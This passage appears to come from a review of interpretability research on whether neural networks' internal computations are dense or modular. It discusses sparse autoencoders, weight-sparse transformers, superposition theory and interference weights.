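Shared resources include position, layer norm and neurons that matter on almost every prompt. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some SAE features active on a large share of tokens track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The features that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model, while those for paragraphs and sentences are prominent before layer 10. The paper suggests that the model keeps this information available because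 position is always relevant. For example, predicting a full stop requires some information about how long the sentence already is.

These links are real, but they pass through a few hubs, which can make modules harder to detect without merging them. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 hub neurons in Llama, out of about 430,000 neurons in the layers they searched.

### Networks trained to have separate groups

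Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured how well the neurons on either side of a weight matrix divide into matching groups. Their score is

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

With two groups, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups, and Pythia-70M gave similar results. For two equal groups, a C of 0.6 corresponds to a Q of only 0.1. The true difference from chance is probably even smaller, because a search can find groups that score above 0.5 even in a random matrix.

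This supports the claim that ordinary networks are dense, but only for neurons and raw weights. To test whether networks need these links, the researchers assigned neurons to groups arbitrarily and rewarded a high C during training. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no links between groups in any of its components. An ordinary addition network may therefore have dense links that the task does not require.

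The modular networks also had smaller circuits. An ordinary network needed 61% more parameters on average than a modular one to classify an image from CIFAR-10. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different groups, so deleting those parameters can't explain the whole difference, and training must have reorganized the rest of the network too.

However, reducing the weights between groups did not make the groups independent or more specialized. In the CIFAR-10 networks, some groups specialized in classes such as trucks, but so did groups in ordinary networks. A version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry questions showed hardly any specialization with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse. For 80% of examples, no single group in one layer of the modular GPT-2 was enough to predict the answer.

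Golechha and colleagues also give a reason why ordinary training might avoid separate groups. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons. If a layer has room for a million, each half has room for only about 1,000, so splitting it into two separate groups reduces the total to about 2,000. A network that relies on superposition would lose a lot of capacity. But this argument applies only to modules that each have their own neurons, and modules made of features could share neurons.

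### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers also limited the activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

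They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activations. At the same overall loss, circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many links as circuits in dense models.

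The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 links to the rest of the model, so most of their links serve other purposes. A small circuit is therefore not necessarily an isolated module, even in a network built to be sparse.

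A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually. This was not true of dense models, where the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Both results are consistent with ordinary models being dense, but they compare models in terms of individual neurons, channels and weights. The channels of a dense model's residual stream may not align with its features, so some of the sixteenfold difference could come from describing the dense model in the wrong basis.

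### Does the cost of sparsity show that dense links matter?

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If ordinary models could do without their dense links, one might expect sparse models to need little extra computation.

Much of this extra compute may have little to do with how the models' computation is organized. On hardware designed for full matrices, a matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand can take as much work as a full one. Gao and colleagues also attribute some of the extra compute to their training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive and searches inefficiently through possible patterns of links. They expect improvements but doubt sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

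When researchers made a language model sparser without making it larger, its predictions got worse, so the extra weights had been useful. But when they widened a model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. This suggests that a sparsely connected model can make good use of a given number of weights if it has enough neurons.

A dense model could be a compressed version of a wider, sparser one. Each of its weights would be useful because it stores parts of many separate computations. The efficiency that models lose when made sparse is good evidence that ordinary models use most of their weights, but weaker evidence that their features interact densely.

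Gao and colleagues tested this idea by training sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In a sparse model, they changed a channel that encoded the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type of mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that at least some dense computations have a sparse counterpart, though there are only two examples and the sparse models were trained to match the dense one.

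### Interference in theory

Theoretical work shows how compression of this kind could create many small interactions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that receives many on-off inputs and has to report, for every pair, whether both are on. For 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes

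ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

This is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

If few inputs are on at once, the network can work with far fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a small random set of inputs and responds when at least two are on. To check whether both inputs in a particular pair are on, the next layer averages all the neurons that receive both.

Suppose 20 neurons read inputs 1 and 2, and one of them also reads input 7. When only inputs 1 and 7 are on, that neuron outputs 1 and the other 19 output 0. Their average output is 0.05, but the correct answer is 0 because input 2 is off. The result for each pair depends strongly on two inputs and weakly on many others. A graph of this network would have many weak links even if its nodes were exactly the right features.

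These errors can grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct them. They mention weak evidence that GPT2-small does something similar, since small changes to its activations often barely affect its output. If so, the model suppresses many of these faint interactions before they noticeably affect its output.

The theory assumes on-off features that are rarely active, but Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether many real features are sparse. They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the answer for every pair. Some of a model's apparent features may therefore be by-products that no later layer uses, and we would learn little about how the model works from links to them.

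### A dense solution that training found

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the same task, usually with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. The networks learned a dense solution instead of the sparse one. Every neuron depended on every input and contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own neuron.

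Each neuron had one of two weights for each input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, there are therefore four types of neuron. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
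| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last types, subtracting the two in the middle and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The next layer can do this for every pair at once, using all the neurons for each pair and averaging out much of the interference from other inputs.

This is the clearest example of training producing a dense solution when a sparse one was available. The set-up may have favored the dense solution, because the network had a very large output matrix and was trained with weight decay, which penalizes one large weight more than several small ones with the same total.

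The density also depends on the choice of nodes. Ignoring interference, each output depends on only two inputs, so a graph that links inputs directly to outputs needs 9,900 of 495,000 possible links, or 2%. LIB's graphs of language models also skip the hidden neurons, so dense use of neurons inside an MLP would not by itself make the graphs dense. But the 2% graph has no separate modules either, because every two inputs share an output.

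### Are interference weights real interactions?

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that interference is unavoidable when features share dimensions. Even with the right features, some of the weights between them are accidental and do not help the model. In one experiment they trained two small networks on the same task from different random starting points. The useful weights were large in both networks, but the accidental weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

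Interference weights could be defined in two ways. One definition is the difference between the model's weights and those it would have if it didn't need to compress its features. The other counts any weight whose removal doesn't make the loss worse. Discarding small weights does not separate interference weights from useful ones, because the two can be the same size.

Interference affects the output, and it may help explain why tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a network give wrong outputs. It belongs in a graph used to predict such failures, but it is mostly noise when the goal is to find out what the model has learned.

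A graph for a single prompt avoids much of this problem because it can leave out inactive features. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of linked features were never active together in millions of tokens. LIB could not exclude links this way, because a typical direction in its basis has a nonzero value on almost every token.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures how much density remains without the interference. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and described it in terms of tokens, positions, sparse MLP features and outputs. About 331 million direct weights connect pairs of these parts, all through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

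Some of these weights were clearly accidental. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the correct continuation is "E", but the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

The researchers ranked the weights by how much they affected the model's predictions. Removing the lowest-ranked 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, so most of the apparent density was unimportant. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1. With the same allowed increase in loss, a step of GPT2-small needed 5 to 20% of its edges in the LIB experiment.

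The remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers estimate that even the weights most effective at lowering the loss outnumber the original parameters. Using sparse features and removing interference were therefore not enough to make this model's interactions simple. This is some of the best evidence for real density, although the researchers suspect that a better set of features would make the graph sparser.

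### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If models consisted entirely of sparse features, larger SAEs should eventually explain nearly all of their activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part that SAEs fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They could predict about half of this error with a linear function of the original activation, and that half could include features that the SAE had not yet learned.

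By contrast, the other half, the nonlinear error, stayed about the same in the middle layers of Gemma 2 as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features did not change. Adding either half of the error back to the SAE's output improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that half.

One possible explanation is that activations have a dense component that no sparse dictionary can capture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a proposed model in which this component is spread over so many dimensions that a few extra directions cannot absorb it. An SAE trained to use few features could then leave some of the component unexplained even if the training worked perfectly. According to the review, nobody has yet identified such a component in a trained model.

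A weak search could also leave activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues tested one version of this by choosing the active features with a slower but better method. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. The choice of active features was therefore not the main problem, though the dictionary itself might have been.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than general SAEs for the same Gemma model, and a smaller share of that error was linearly predictable. The general SAEs evidently lacked the capacity to learn some ordinary features. But specialization did not remove the nonlinear error, which is the hardest part to explain.

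Even a truly dense component would not rule out modules, because it could belong to a single module that uses many directions at once, just as a group of 500 fully connected nodes can be separate from the rest of a graph. SAE errors show that current sparse descriptions are incomplete, but the size of an error does not show which parts of the model it connects.
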